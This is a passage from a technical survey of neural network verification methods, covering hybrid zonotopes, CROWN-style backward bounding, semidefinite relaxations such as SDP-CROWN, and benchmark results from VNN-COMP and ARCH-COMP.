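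Some of NNV's "safe" answers may not be proofs either, because its entry included the probabilistic mode for large networks and the results don't separate those answers from the ones computed with star sets. This uncertainty particularly affects CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where NNV seems to do better than PyRAT. Ladner and colleagues list machine-checkable proofs of safety as a long-term goal for the contest.

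### Networks that control physical systems

Set-based tools have a clearer role when a network controls a machine. The network runs repeatedly, each time on a state that its previous decision helped produce, so a verifier has to compute the set of states the system can reach during one control period and use that set as the starting point for the next.

ARCH-COMP, another annual competition, has a category for such systems, with 12 benchmarks in 2026. One concerns a car with adaptive cruise control whose network has five layers of 20 neurons. The car ahead suddenly brakes, and the tool must show that the distance stays safe for the next five seconds. The network makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, so the analysis passes through it about 50 times, and each pass can enlarge the set.

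Losing track of how the control depends on the state is especially harmful here. Suppose the state x lies between 0 and 1, the network outputs u = x, and the next state is x − u, which is always 0. A program that stores only the ranges of x and u computes a range of −1 to 1 for the next state, and this range grows with every step. A zonotope represents x and u with the same generator, so they cancel exactly.

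Four tools took part, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the physical system.
- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the system. A Taylor model is a polynomial with a guaranteed error bound.
- CROWN-Reach, from α,β-CROWN's developers, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models.
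- immrax has one method based on boxes and a newer one based on polytopes in half-space description.

immrax's newer method gets its bounds on the network from CROWN, so it can keep a half-space description of the system's state without mapping that polytope through the network's layers. CROWN-Reach likewise needs a set for the physical system, even though it uses none inside the network.

NNV's *VNN-COMP & ARCH-COMP* page lists an entry for every year from 2019 to 2025 and announces one for 2026, but NNV is not among the four tools in Sasaki and colleagues' report. They ran all the tools on the same hardware but did not rank them, because the choice of benchmarks can favour some over others. The tools also do not always solve the same problem. In most of the benchmark systems, the network's output stays fixed until the next control period, but immrax can only model a network that reacts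 continuously, so its results apply to a slightly different system.

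## Hybrid zonotopes and exact sets without splitting, 2022 onward

Exact methods based on polytopes or star sets need a separate set for every combination of active and inactive neurons that occurs. A hybrid zonotope stores the union of these sets as one object, using one variable, restricted to −1 or 1, for each unstable neuron. The object grows linearly with the number of neurons, and affine maps remain matrix products. Checking whether the set reaches U is still difficult, because it requires searching over the values of those variables. Between 2023 and 2026, three research groups ran experiments with exact sets on networks of up to 240 neurons.

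### Constrained zonotopes

Cutting an ordinary zonotope c + Gα usually produces a set that is not a zonotope. Cutting a constrained zonotope gives another constrained zonotope, because its definition also requires α to satisfy linear equalities Aα = d. The α values that satisfy these equalities form a flat slice of the box of α values, and the constrained zonotope is the affine image of that slice. J. K. Scott and colleagues introduced these sets in 2016 to estimate the state of physical systems and detect faults.

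Equalities can express a cut with the help of one extra coordinate. Suppose a program keeps only the points with h·x ≤ g, and the smallest value of h·x over the zonotope is m. Then h·x must lie between m and g, which is the same as

h·x = (g + m)/2 + α_new(g − m)/2, with α_new between −1 and 1.

Substituting x = c + Gα makes this a linear equality in the coordinates of α. For the right half of the hexagon from the earlier examples, y₁ = α₁ + α₃ must lie between 0 and 2, so the equality is α₁ + α₃ = 1 + α₄. The new coordinate α₄ has a generator of zeros because it only enforces the cut.

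As before, an affine map changes only c and G, not the equalities. Kamath, Vinod and colleagues (2025) note in *Set-based Optimal, Robust, and Resilient Control with Applications to Autonomous Precision Landing* that a set is a constrained zonotope if and only if it is a bounded convex polytope.

Constrained zonotopes therefore represent the same shapes as star sets. They are star sets whose predicate polytope is a slice of a box. The equalities make it simple to intersect two sets. Intersecting c₁ + G₁α and c₂ + G₂α′ means requiring the two expressions to be equal, which adds one equality per coordinate.

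### Adding binary variables

Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, added binary variables to represent physical systems that switch between modes. A hybrid zonotope is the set of points

x = c + Gα + Hβ, where Aα + Bβ = d,

with each coordinate of α between −1 and 1 and each coordinate of β equal to −1 or 1. For example, x = α + 2β gives the interval from −3 to −1 when β is −1, and the interval from 1 to 3 when β is 1.

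Fixing every coordinate of β leaves a constrained zonotope with centre c + Hβ and equalities Aα = d − Bβ. With N binary variables, the set is a union of up to 2ᴺ constrained zonotopes, some of which may be empty because their equalities have no solution. Bird and colleagues also show that, conversely, every finite union of constrained zonotopes is a hybrid zonotope. A single hybrid zonotope can therefore exactly represent the triangle with a spike from the opening example, which no single polytope can do.

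A program applies an affine map by multiplying c, G and H by W and adding the bias to c. Applying an affine map is the only basic operation in Bird and colleagues' list that does not make the representation larger. Intersections, for instance, add equalities and usually variables.

### One ReLU as a hybrid zonotope

The graph of a ReLU is the set of pairs (v, x) with x = max(v, 0). For v between −a and a, it is a flat segment from (−a, 0) to (0, 0) and a sloping one from (0, 0) to (a, a). *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) builds this graph from three copies of one parallelogram.

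The first copy has corners (−a, 0), (0, 0), (a, a) and (0, a), so the two segments are its lower and right-hand edges. The second copy lies below the first and touches it along the flat segment, while the third lies to the right of the first and touches it along the sloping segment. The graph is therefore the intersection of the first copy with the union of the other two, and one binary variable is enough to choose between those two.

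With a = 2, the first copy is v = α₁ + α₂, x = 1 + α₁. The union is v = 2β + α₃ + α₄, x = β + α₃. Requiring the two to agree gives

α₁ + α₂ = 2β + α₃ + α₄
1 + α₁ = β + α₃.

If β = 1, the equalities force α₂ = 1 and α₄ = −1, so v and x both equal 1 + α₁ and the neuron is active. If β = −1, they force α₁ = −1 and α₃ = 1, so x is 0 while v ranges from −2 to 0. The encoding uses four continuous variables, one binary variable and two equalities.

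### A whole network as one set

Ortiz and colleagues encode a network by placing copies of this graph side by side, one per neuron, and then connecting the layers. Each neuron's input must equal the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus the bias, which adds a third equality per neuron. A network with N neurons therefore needs 4N continuous variables, N binary variables and 3N equalities, plus the variables that describe the inputs. The weights are coefficients in the equalities, so applying an affine map doesn't require eliminating any variables.

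The hexagon layer has two neurons, and its input set is a cube in three variables. The layer's hybrid zonotope has 11 continuous variables, two binary variables and six equalities. The four settings of the binary variables give the same four pieces that the star-set algorithm stored separately.

For an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons and five inputs, the same formula gives 1,205 continuous variables, 300 binary variables and 900 equalities. A list of star sets could in principle reach 2³⁰⁰ entries. Zhang and Xu had already computed exact output sets for networks in a control loop in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022), but Ortiz and colleagues report that the size of that earlier representation grows exponentially.

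The number of pieces is the same as before, and most settings of β are empty. Ortiz and colleagues trained a 40-neuron network with two inputs to approximate cos(x₁) + sin(x₂). Only 829 of its 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) settings satisfied the equalities. A 12-neuron controller had 32 non-empty settings out of 4,096. After they followed that controller for five time steps from a small set of starting states, the resulting set had 60 binary variables but only eight non-empty settings.

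They also analysed a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s, with 784 inputs and ten neurons. The input sets were boxes around each digit's average image. Each box needs only 784 generators, far fewer than its vertices. The exact output ranges showed that changing pixels by about 0.3 standard deviations could cause some errors. But ten neurons is very few for an image network and allows at most 1,024 pieces.

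### Where the difficulty goes

A hybrid zonotope is empty if no allowed α and β satisfy its equalities. Checking this requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables can take only discrete values. Bird and colleagues note that this feasibility problem is NP-complete. To verify a network, a program intersects the network's output set with U and checks whether the result is empty. Finding the exact range of one output takes two mixed-integer linear programs with a hybrid zonotope, but only two linear programs with a star set.

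A solver usually starts by letting every binary variable take any value between −1 and 1. In the encoding above, this turns the graph of the ReLU into the triangle that approximate star sets use. If the resulting linear program has no solution, the set is empty. Otherwise the solver fixes one binary variable at each of its two values in turn and solves the linear program again.

In the opening example, the unsafe region was y₁ ≥ 2 and y₂ ≥ 0.25. The first linear program has a solution, because the convex relaxation overlaps this region. The solver might then fix the second neuron as inactive. This makes y₂ zero and rules out two of the four patterns at once. With the second neuron active, the relaxation still overlaps the region, so the solver also has to fix the first neuron. Neither of the two remaining patterns reaches the region, so the solver proves the layer safe after five linear programs.

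The splitting now happens inside the solver, and only as far as needed to answer the question. A mixed-integer solver can discard many pieces with one linear program, whereas the exact star-set algorithm visits every non-empty piece. In the worst case, the solver still has to try all 2ᴺ settings of the binary variables. Bird and colleagues suggest keeping a list of the non-empty settings and extending it whenever new binary variables appear. This avoids repeated searches, but the list can grow exponentially.

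The hybrid zonotope adds little for a single yes-or-no question. Ortiz and colleagues acknowledge that other verifiers already wrote ReLU networks directly as mixed-integer programs. But a program can reuse the set of all input–output pairs, which stays valid when the permitted inputs change, by intersecting it with the new input set. The program can also combine the set with a model of a physical system.

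The verifier PyRAT also implements hybrid zonotopes. According to *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), they work only on small networks for now because the mixed-integer programs are so hard to solve.

### Convolutional networks with fewer neurons

One response is to encode fewer neurons exactly. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) first rewrites each convolutional layer as an ordinary layer with a large, mostly zero weight matrix, then shrinks the network while keeping the result sound.

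The method scores each neuron by multiplying the width of its output range by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights. If the score is at most a chosen limit ρ, the method removes the neuron and adds its possible contribution to the next layer's biases as an interval. For example, a neuron with outputs between 0.2 and 0.3 and outgoing weights 2 and −1 has a score of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Removing it adds the interval [0.4, 0.6] to one bias and [−0.3, −0.2] to the other.

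A second parameter, γ, determines which of the remaining unstable neurons get a binary variable. If a neuron's range lies mostly on one side of zero, the triangle is small and a reasonable substitute for the exact graph. With γ = 0.5, a neuron that ranges from −1 to 4 gets a triangle, because the ratio of the range's shorter side to its longer side is 0.25, which is less than γ. When ρ and γ are both zero, the result is exact.

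Zhang and Xu compared their method with α-CROWN, which tightens linear bounds but does not split, on two MNIST networks and 1,000 images. In each test, every pixel above a brightness threshold could take any value in a narrow, nearly black range. With the smallest changes, both methods proved the same share of images robust. With the largest, hybrid zonotopes proved 69.2% robust on the smaller network and α-CROWN 67.9%. On the larger network, hybrid zonotopes proved 68.8% and α-CROWN 66.7%, a difference of 21 images, but hybrid zonotopes took 3.6 seconds on average and α-CROWN 0.7. A comparison with α,β-CROWN, which does split, would better show whether the binary variables are worthwhile.

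Zhang and Xu's largest network, a CIFAR-10 classifier, has 62,464 neurons. The reduction left 3,295 when each pixel could change by 0.001, and 3,812 when it could change by 0.01. They describe this as a 90% cut in every layer, but for the larger change the last of the six layers kept 269 of its 512 neurons. Reducing the network and computing the reachable set took 3.19 seconds on average. They don't report what share of CIFAR-10 images they proved robust, so the result shows that the method can compute a set for a network this large, but not that the set is tight enough to prove any image robust.

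### Training until the output set is safe

Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, use the exact set to repair an unsafe network. An emptiness test alone is a poor training signal because it doesn't measure how far the network is from being safe. They therefore use r, the smallest scale of the input set at which its outputs still touch U. The network is safe exactly when r is greater than 1, so they train it to increase r.

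Computing r requires solving a mixed-integer program, whose solution can stay constant when the weights change slightly, making the gradient zero. Chung and Kousik therefore train on a smoothed linear relaxation. Every five iterations they run the exact emptiness test, and stop when it proves the network safe.

The test networks had two inputs and two outputs. The input set was a square, and the unsafe set was another square. The table gives the average times.

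| Hidden layers | Total time (s) | One training step (s) | One exact test (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 × 60 | 2.8 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 1 × 120 | 11.0 | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| 1 × 240 | 47.9 | 11.89 | 0.32 |
| 2 × 120 | 47.4 | 11.76 | 0.42 |
| 3 × 80 | 48.7 | 11.83 | 1.40 |

Their laboratory's earlier method, whose representation grows exponentially, took 1,598 seconds with 20 neurons and timed out with 30. With 240 neurons, computing the gradient, which involves inverting large matrices, took nearly 98% of the new method's training time, so the exact test was not the bottleneck.

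Chung and Kousik found the speed of the exact test surprising and suggest that optimisations in the solver Gurobi may explain it. The small number of inputs probably helped too. The hyperplane bound limits one layer of 240 neurons to 28,921 regions in a two-dimensional input space, far fewer than 2²⁴⁰. Depth also matters, since the test took more than four times as long with three layers of 80 neurons as with one layer of 240. These times are therefore a poor guide to how long the test would take on an ACAS Xu network, which has only slightly more neurons but five inputs and six hidden layers.

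The method also handles non-convex sets. Chung and Kousik trained a controller with three hidden neurons to keep a simple moving object inside a non-convex region, which took 625 iterations and 12.6 seconds. They also trained a 20-neuron network to choose manoeuvres for a drifting car that had to park without hitting obstacles. A second network with 24 neurons predicted the car's path, and they enlarged the obstacles to allow for its errors. They estimated the largest prediction error by sampling, so the guarantee for the car holds only if no larger error exists.

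### Recurrent networks, forwards and backwards

Each layer of a recurrent network receives its own previous output as well as the current output of the layer before it, which gives the network memory. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies a system in which one recurrent network controls another that models a machine.

Both signals entering a layer depend on the same starting state, so treating them as independent sets would allow combinations that never occur. Zhang and Xu stack the two sets but keep their common variables and equalities, so that both signals come from the same starting state.

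The result is a hybrid zonotope of pairs (x₁, xₜ), where x₁ is the starting state and xₜ is the state at step t. To find where the system can be at step t, a program restricts x₁ to the initial set and keeps xₜ. To find which starting states lead to an unsafe region, it restricts xₜ to that region and keeps x₁. Keeping one state only requires deleting the other's rows from c, G and H.

The number of extra variables depends only on the unstable neurons. Zhang and Xu can also cap the number of binary variables. They rank all unstable neurons, across every layer and time step, by the area of their triangles. The neurons with the largest triangles keep their exact encoding, and the rest are encoded by their triangles. Raising the cap never makes the resulting set larger.

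Finding the unstable neurons requires knowing each neuron's range. Computing exact ranges would mean solving two mixed-integer programs per neuron, so Zhang and Xu use quick bounds from CROWN. The set remains exact because the encoding only needs an interval that contains the true range. Looser bounds can, however, add unnecessary binary variables.

Zhang and Xu's main example is a pair of carts connected by springs. A network with four memory units models the carts, and one with eight controls them. For a small box of starting states, the number of unstable neurons grew from three at step 2 to nine at step 5, so the exact set at step 5 had at most 512 pieces. Capping the number of binary variables at two gave visibly larger sets that still contained the exact ones. Zhang and Xu also worked backwards from a small unsafe region to find the starting states that reach it at step 5 and the paths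 that lead there. These results are exact for the network that models the carts, but do not account for differences between that network and the carts.

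## Computing bounds in chosen directions without building the set, 2018 to 2026

Most safety checks require only bounds on how far the reachable set extends in a few directions, such as the difference between two output scores. For an affine map, a verifier can compute these bounds exactly without constructing the image, because maximizing a linear function over the image is the same, up to a constant, as maximizing another linear function over the original set. At each ReLU, the verifier has to approximate or split into cases, and most of the research since 2018 has focused on tightening those approximations.

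### Moving the question back to the original set

Let ℓ be a direction in the output space of the layer y = Wx + b, where x lies in a set X. Since ℓ·(Wx + b) = (Wᵀℓ)·x + ℓ·b,

max of ℓ·y over the image = max of (Wᵀℓ)·x over X, plus ℓ·b.

The function that gives this maximum for each ℓ is called the support function of the set. The identity holds for every W, including singular ones, and using it adds only one matrix-vector product.

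In the hexagon example, W has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), b is zero and X is the cube. For ℓ = (1, −1), Wᵀℓ is (1, −1, 0), so the bound is the maximum of x₁ − x₂ over the cube. This is 2, the same bound that Fourier–Motzkin elimination gave by pairing inequalities.

For the 50-dimensional box mapped to five dimensions, computing the bound in one direction takes 250 multiplications and a sum of 50 absolute values. This saves work because the program computes bounds only in the directions it needs. A program that needed the bound for every facet would have to repeat the calculation 460,600 times.

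### Template polytopes

A template polytope has sides whose directions are fixed beforehand, so a verifier only has to compute how far out each side lies. For a single affine layer, this takes one linear program per direction over the original polytope. The result always contains the true image, but a poor choice of directions makes it loose.

Entesari and Fazlyab choose the directions automatically. For an input polytope Ax ≤ d, they use the rows of AW†, where W† is the pseudoinverse of the weight matrix W. These are the directions of the output polytope's true sides unless W reduces the set's dimension. In that case, variable elimination would produce new directions, but they skip it and still use the rows of AW†.

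For the hexagon, their rule gives the directions (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (1, 1) and their opposites, up to scaling. The rule is a heuristic, and none of these directions is perpendicular to a side of the hexagon. The bound in each is 4. The resulting polygon limits y₁ − y₂ to 8/3, compared with 4 for the box and 2 for the hexagon. It also limits y₁ only to 8/3, while the box gives the correct limit of 2. The polygon and the box both have area 16, and the hexagon has area 12.

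For whole networks, Entesari and Fazlyab bound each direction with DeepPoly, a fast approximate method, instead of linear programs. They split the input box until the bound is accurate enough. When a network controls a physical system, they return to the initial box at every time step, so the over-approximation at one step doesn't enlarge the next. For a quadrotor with six state variables, they computed 426 bounds over 12 steps in 214 seconds. They acknowledge that the time needed to split the input box can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

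### Carrying a direction backward through ReLUs

DeepPoly and CROWN extend the identity to networks by replacing each unstable ReLU with linear bounds. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduce DeepPoly with a small network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. Its first two neurons compute

v₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
v₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂),

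and the next layer computes v₁ + v₂. Both neurons' inputs range from −2 to 2, so the upper side of the triangle relaxation gives v₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 and v₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. Adding these gives

v₁ + v₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The true maximum is 2. Adding the two neurons' separate maxima would give 4, but the backward method gives a tighter bound because x₂ cancels before the program maximises anything.

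The program starts with a direction ℓ at the output and multiplies it by Wᵀ, as in the identity. To get an upper bound on the output, at each ReLU layer it replaces neurons that have positive coefficients with their upper lines and neurons that have negative coefficients with their lower lines. Each replacement multiplies the coefficient by the line's slope and adds a constant to the bound. The program then continues with the previous layer's weights until only the network's inputs remain.

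Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, developed the same approach under the name CROWN, which also handles smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh. They give a formula for the final step, which maximises a linear bound over the input set. Over a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, the maximum is the bound's value at the centre plus ρ times the length of the coefficient vector. Over a box, it is the value at the centre plus the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, each multiplied by the box's half-width in that coordinate.

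Carrying one direction from the output of an ACAS Xu network back to its inputs takes about 13,000 multiplications. But the lines that bound each neuron's output depend on that neuron's range, so the program must first find the range of every neuron in the earlier layers by running backward passes from it. Zhang and colleagues could still compute a robustness guarantee for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one CPU core.

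Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that the backward pass amounts to Fourier–Motzkin elimination. It avoids the usual rapid growth in the number of inequalities because there is only one function to maximise and each neuron has one upper and one lower line, so each elimination replaces one expression with another. Singh and colleagues dropped one of the triangle's two lower sides for this reason, since keeping both would have given a sum of p neurons 2ᵖ possible lower bounds after one substitution.

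DeepPoly gives a neuron's lower line a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, allows any slope from 0 to 1 and adjusts the slopes by gradient steps to improve the final bound.

The choice of direction matters at the output too. In the full version of Singh and colleagues' example, the two outputs range from 1 to 5.5 and from 0 to 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which output is larger. Carrying the difference between the outputs backward through the network shows that the first exceeds the second by at least 1.

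### Splitting neurons to regain completeness

Suppose a property requires v₁ + v₂ ≤ 2.5. The bound of 3 is inconclusive, so a branch-and-bound verifier splits neuron v₁ into its inactive and active cases and bounds each separately. Where v₁ is inactive, the sum is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2. Where v₁ is active, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits v₂ as well. The sum is then either 2x₁ or x₁ + x₂, and neither exceeds 2. The verifier thus proves the property with three final pieces, one fewer than the network's four sign patterns.

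These bounds maximise over the whole input box, even though each piece covers only part of it. β-CROWN uses the cuts without solving a linear program. Take the piece where both neurons are inactive, so that x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, and suppose the program needs the maximum of x₁. The box alone gives 1. For any non-negative β₁ and β₂,

x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

on this piece, because the subtracted terms are never positive. With β₁ = β₂ = 1/2, the right-hand side is 0, which is the true maximum.

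The program adjusts the β values and the slopes together by gradient steps, and can do this for many pieces at once on a GPU. Once it has split every unstable neuron, the network is affine on each piece and the best β values give the exact maximum, so the method is complete in principle. α,β-CROWN combines these techniques and won VNN-COMP in 2024 and 2026.

### The single-neuron barrier

Better slopes cannot improve the bound of 3 in the example. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons receive an input of 1, and the triangle allows each to output up to 1.5. Any method that relaxes the two ReLUs separately therefore allows a sum of 3.

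Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and several methods based on dual problems all fit one framework. They proved that none of these methods can give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the tightest convex relaxation of each individual activation function. For a ReLU, that relaxation is the triangle.

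They then measured how good that linear program is, using more than 22 CPU-years of computation on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. For each image, they compared the largest pixel change the linear program could prove harmless with the smallest change for which an attack succeeded. The smallest successful change was 1.5 to 5 times larger. The true threshold lies between the two, so a weak attack could explain part of the gap. But the linear program was only slightly better than a much faster existing method, which suggests that further work on single-neuron relaxations would bring little improvement.

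One way past the barrier is to constrain several neurons together. In the example, v₁ + v₂ ≤ 2 holds for every input, and adding it removes the impossible sum of 3. Several verifiers since 2019 have derived such constraints for small groups of neurons.

The tighter single-neuron relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also overcomes the barrier. Here it gives v₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and v₂ ≤ 1 − x₂, which together imply v₁ + v₂ ≤ 2. A neuron can have exponentially many inequalities of this kind, but their algorithm takes only linear time to find the one that a given point violates most. In their tests, a fast backward method using these inequalities verified more images than the best possible single-neuron relaxation.

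### Quadratic constraints on groups of neurons

Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, return to template polytopes but compute the bound in each direction with a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem in which a symmetric matrix M of unknowns must be positive semidefinite (vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v). Such programs can handle products of neurons' values, which linear programs cannot.

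Products can describe a ReLU exactly. If a neuron has input x and output v, the conditions

v ≥ 0, v ≥ x and v(x − v) ≥ 0

force v to equal either 0 or x, whichever is larger. The semidefinite program relaxes these conditions, so its bounds are still over-approximations. To tighten them, Khalife and colleagues add constraints that connect neurons in blocks of up to ten. They can also compute a template polytope at each hidden layer and use linear programs over it to narrow the next layer's neuron ranges.

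They compared average output ranges on the inputs of ACAS Xu property 1, without splitting. The table gives the range of the first output. Times for the quadratic methods are per bound, and each network needs ten bounds, two for each of its five outputs.

| Method | Average width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, separate neurons | 182 | 8.3 s per bound |
| Quadratic, blocks of neurons | 128 | 239 s per bound |
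| The same with narrower neuron ranges | 93 | 258 s per bound, plus the time to narrow the ranges |
| NNV | 332 | 5.9 s per network |
| α-CROWN | 373 | 3.1 s per network |
| CORA | 5,242 | 0.16 s per network |

The tightest version produces a range three quarters narrower than α-CROWN's but takes at least 43 minutes of solver time per network. A branch-and-bound verifier could split the problem many times in that period, so the comparison is biased towards the quadratic method. It may be more practical to pass the quadratic method's neuron ranges to α-CROWN, since doing so made α-CROWN's output ranges about a third narrower.

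Khalife and colleagues also proved properties 1, 3 and 4 on all the networks to which they apply, splitting the input set where necessary. Property 3 requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score, but the score below it can differ between inputs. They tested a weighted sum of the four differences yᵢ − y₁, where y₁ is the score for "clear of conflict". If the sum is negative, at least one difference is negative, so a single direction can cover inputs with different lowest scores.

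### Why boxes fit balls badly

Robustness tests often limit the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, which makes the input set a ball. CROWN maximises the final linear function over the ball exactly. But it derives each neuron's lines from that neuron's range alone, so they must hold over the whole box of ranges. A box around a ball of radius ρ in n dimensions has corners at distance √n·ρ from its centre. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, that is about 55 times the radius.

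Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, show how this affects the bounds. Suppose the ball is centred at zero and the program needs an upper bound on the sum of n ReLUs. Since

max(0, x) = x/2 + |x|/2,

a bound with slope 1/2 needs a constant at least as large as the sum of the |xᵢ|/2. Over the box, this sum reaches nρ/2. Over the ball, it reaches only √n·ρ/2, because the coordinates can't all be large at once.

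SDP-CROWN obtains the smaller constant with one extra parameter λ > 0 per layer. For each neuron,

|x|/2 ≤ 1/(8λ) + λx²/2.

The squares add up to at most ρ² on the ball, so the total is at most n/(8λ) + λρ²/2. Minimizing over λ gives a bound of √n·ρ/2. Chiu and colleagues derive a general version of this bound from a semidefinite program, but their verifier only evaluates a formula. The full semidefinite program has about n² unknowns per layer, and solving it would take time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons.

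The SDP-CROWN evaluation used 200 images on each of nine networks. Verified accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, with about 65,000 neurons, SDP-CROWN reached 63.5% in 73 seconds per image, while α-CROWN reached 2.5% and β-CROWN 5%. An attack established an upper bound of 72.5% for any verifier.

These networks were unusually favourable because Chiu and colleagues had retrained them to have small Lipschitz constants, which limit how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants alone gave 47.5% on the largest network in about a second. On the smallest MNIST network, GCP-CROWN, which adds further constraints to branch and bound, reached 41%, against 32.5% for SDP-CROWN. A full semidefinite program reached 53% on that network, but it took about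 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other eight networks.

### How a weight matrix distorts a ball

An affine map turns a ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in another whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the error from enlarging the set geometric loss, and the error from choosing a poor linear bound over that set functional loss. α-CROWN has no functional loss for its box, but the box can be far too large. SDP-CROWN uses a smaller set but takes its slopes from α-CROWN, where they were chosen for the box, so these may not suit the smaller set.

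If the input set is a ball of radius 1 instead of the cube, the hexagon's weight matrix maps it to an ellipse that reaches √3 ≈ 1.73 from its centre along the diagonal (1, 1) but only 1 along (1, −1). The smallest box around the ellipse loses precision along (1, −1), where it reaches 2. SDP-CROWN's enclosing ellipsoid is a disc of radius √3, so it reaches 1.73 in that direction, and intersecting it with the box doesn't reduce that.

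The disc is too wide by a factor of √3, the condition number of W (the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest). Chiu and colleagues show that, in general, the enclosing ellipsoid is too wide by the condition number of a rescaled W in the direction where the image is narrowest relative to the enclosure. The ellipsoid can also extend in directions where the image has no width. For example, the first layer of one of their MNIST networks maps 784 pixels to 3,136 neurons, so the image is flat in at least 2,352 directions, while an axis-parallel ellipsoid generally extends in all of them.

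### Keeping the affine image

The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, keeps the set as Wx + b with x in the earlier ellipsoid, much as a star set keeps its centre and generators. It still uses the box and the axis-parallel ellipsoid as additional constraints. For an ellipsoidal input set, the result is exact before the first ReLU. At later layers, the affine map adds no error, but errors from earlier layers remain. The method also chooses its slopes freely, which reduces the functional loss.

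The difficulty is computing the constant in the linear bound. In the simplest case, the input set is the unit ball and the image z = Wx is centred at zero. Giving each neuron its own λⱼ leads to the bound

|zⱼ|/2 ≤ 1/(8λⱼ) + λⱼzⱼ²/2.

The program must then find the largest possible value of the sum of the λⱼzⱼ². This sum equals xᵀMx, where M = WᵀΛW and Λ is the diagonal matrix of the λⱼ. Its maximum over the unit ball is the largest eigenvalue of M. A number σ is an upper bound on this maximum exactly when σI − M is positive semidefinite, where I is the identity matrix, and this is the dense semidefinite constraint. Enforcing it exactly would take too long, because M has a row and a column for every input to the layer and changes whenever the optimiser adjusts a λⱼ.

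The original SDP-CROWN used a cruder condition, which in this case sets σ to the largest λⱼ times the square of W's largest singular value. This ignores how the λⱼ differ between neurons. Chiu and colleagues replace it with scaled diagonal dominance, which requires

σ ≥ Mᵢᵢ + the sum over j ≠ i of (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ|

for every row i, where the scaling factors l are any positive numbers. A classical result, Gershgorin's circle theorem, guarantees that such a σ is at least the largest eigenvalue. Checking it takes only sums of matrix entries.

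For the hexagon's W with both λⱼ equal to 1, M has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2), and its largest eigenvalue is 3. Equal scaling factors give row sums of 2, 2 and 4, so σ = 4. With scaling factors l = (1, 1, 2), all three sums equal 3, which matches the largest eigenvalue. If λ is (1, 0) instead, the largest eigenvalue is 2. Equal scaling factors then give exactly 2, while the older condition still gives 3.

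Scaling works perfectly here because M has no negative entries. When positive and negative entries partly cancel, taking absolute values removes the cancellation, so σ can stay too large.

Convolutional layers make M sparse, because two inputs interact only if they appear in the same filter window. With 4 × 4 filters, each pixel interacts only with pixels in an area of at most 7 × 7. The GPU program computes only the entries of M for these interacting pairs. During branch and bound, it fixes the λⱼ and scaling factors at the values found before the first split, so it computes this term only once.

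### Results on ordinary networks

The main tests used five networks without the special training for small Lipschitz constants. The product of their layers' Lipschitz constants ranges from 325 to 1,132, compared with 0.8 to 5.1 for the nine earlier networks. For the five networks, bounds from this product prove no images robust. Each table cell gives verified accuracy in per cent, then average time per image in seconds. NOR marks ordinary training, and ADV or Adv marks training against attacks. BICCOS, like GCP-CROWN, adds constraints to branch and bound. The attack column gives the highest accuracy any verifier could reach.

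| Network and radius | Attack limit | Original SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | Affine-image | Affine-image with branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST NOR, 0.15 | 98 | 42 / 8 | 30.5 / 112 | 69 / 10 | 86.5 / 27 |
| MNIST ADV, 0.25 | 98.5 | 33 / 8 | 3.5 / 147 | 90.5 / 4 | 96.5 / 7 |
| CIFAR-10 NOR, 8/255 | 75.5 | 34.5 / 7 | 25 / 104 | 51.5 / 21 | 61.5 / 40 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 63.5 | 9 / 8 | 13.5 / 123 | 39.5 / 25 | 49 / 49 |
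| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 53 | 14.5 / 7 | 13.5 / 116 | 37.5 / 21 | 42 / 43 |

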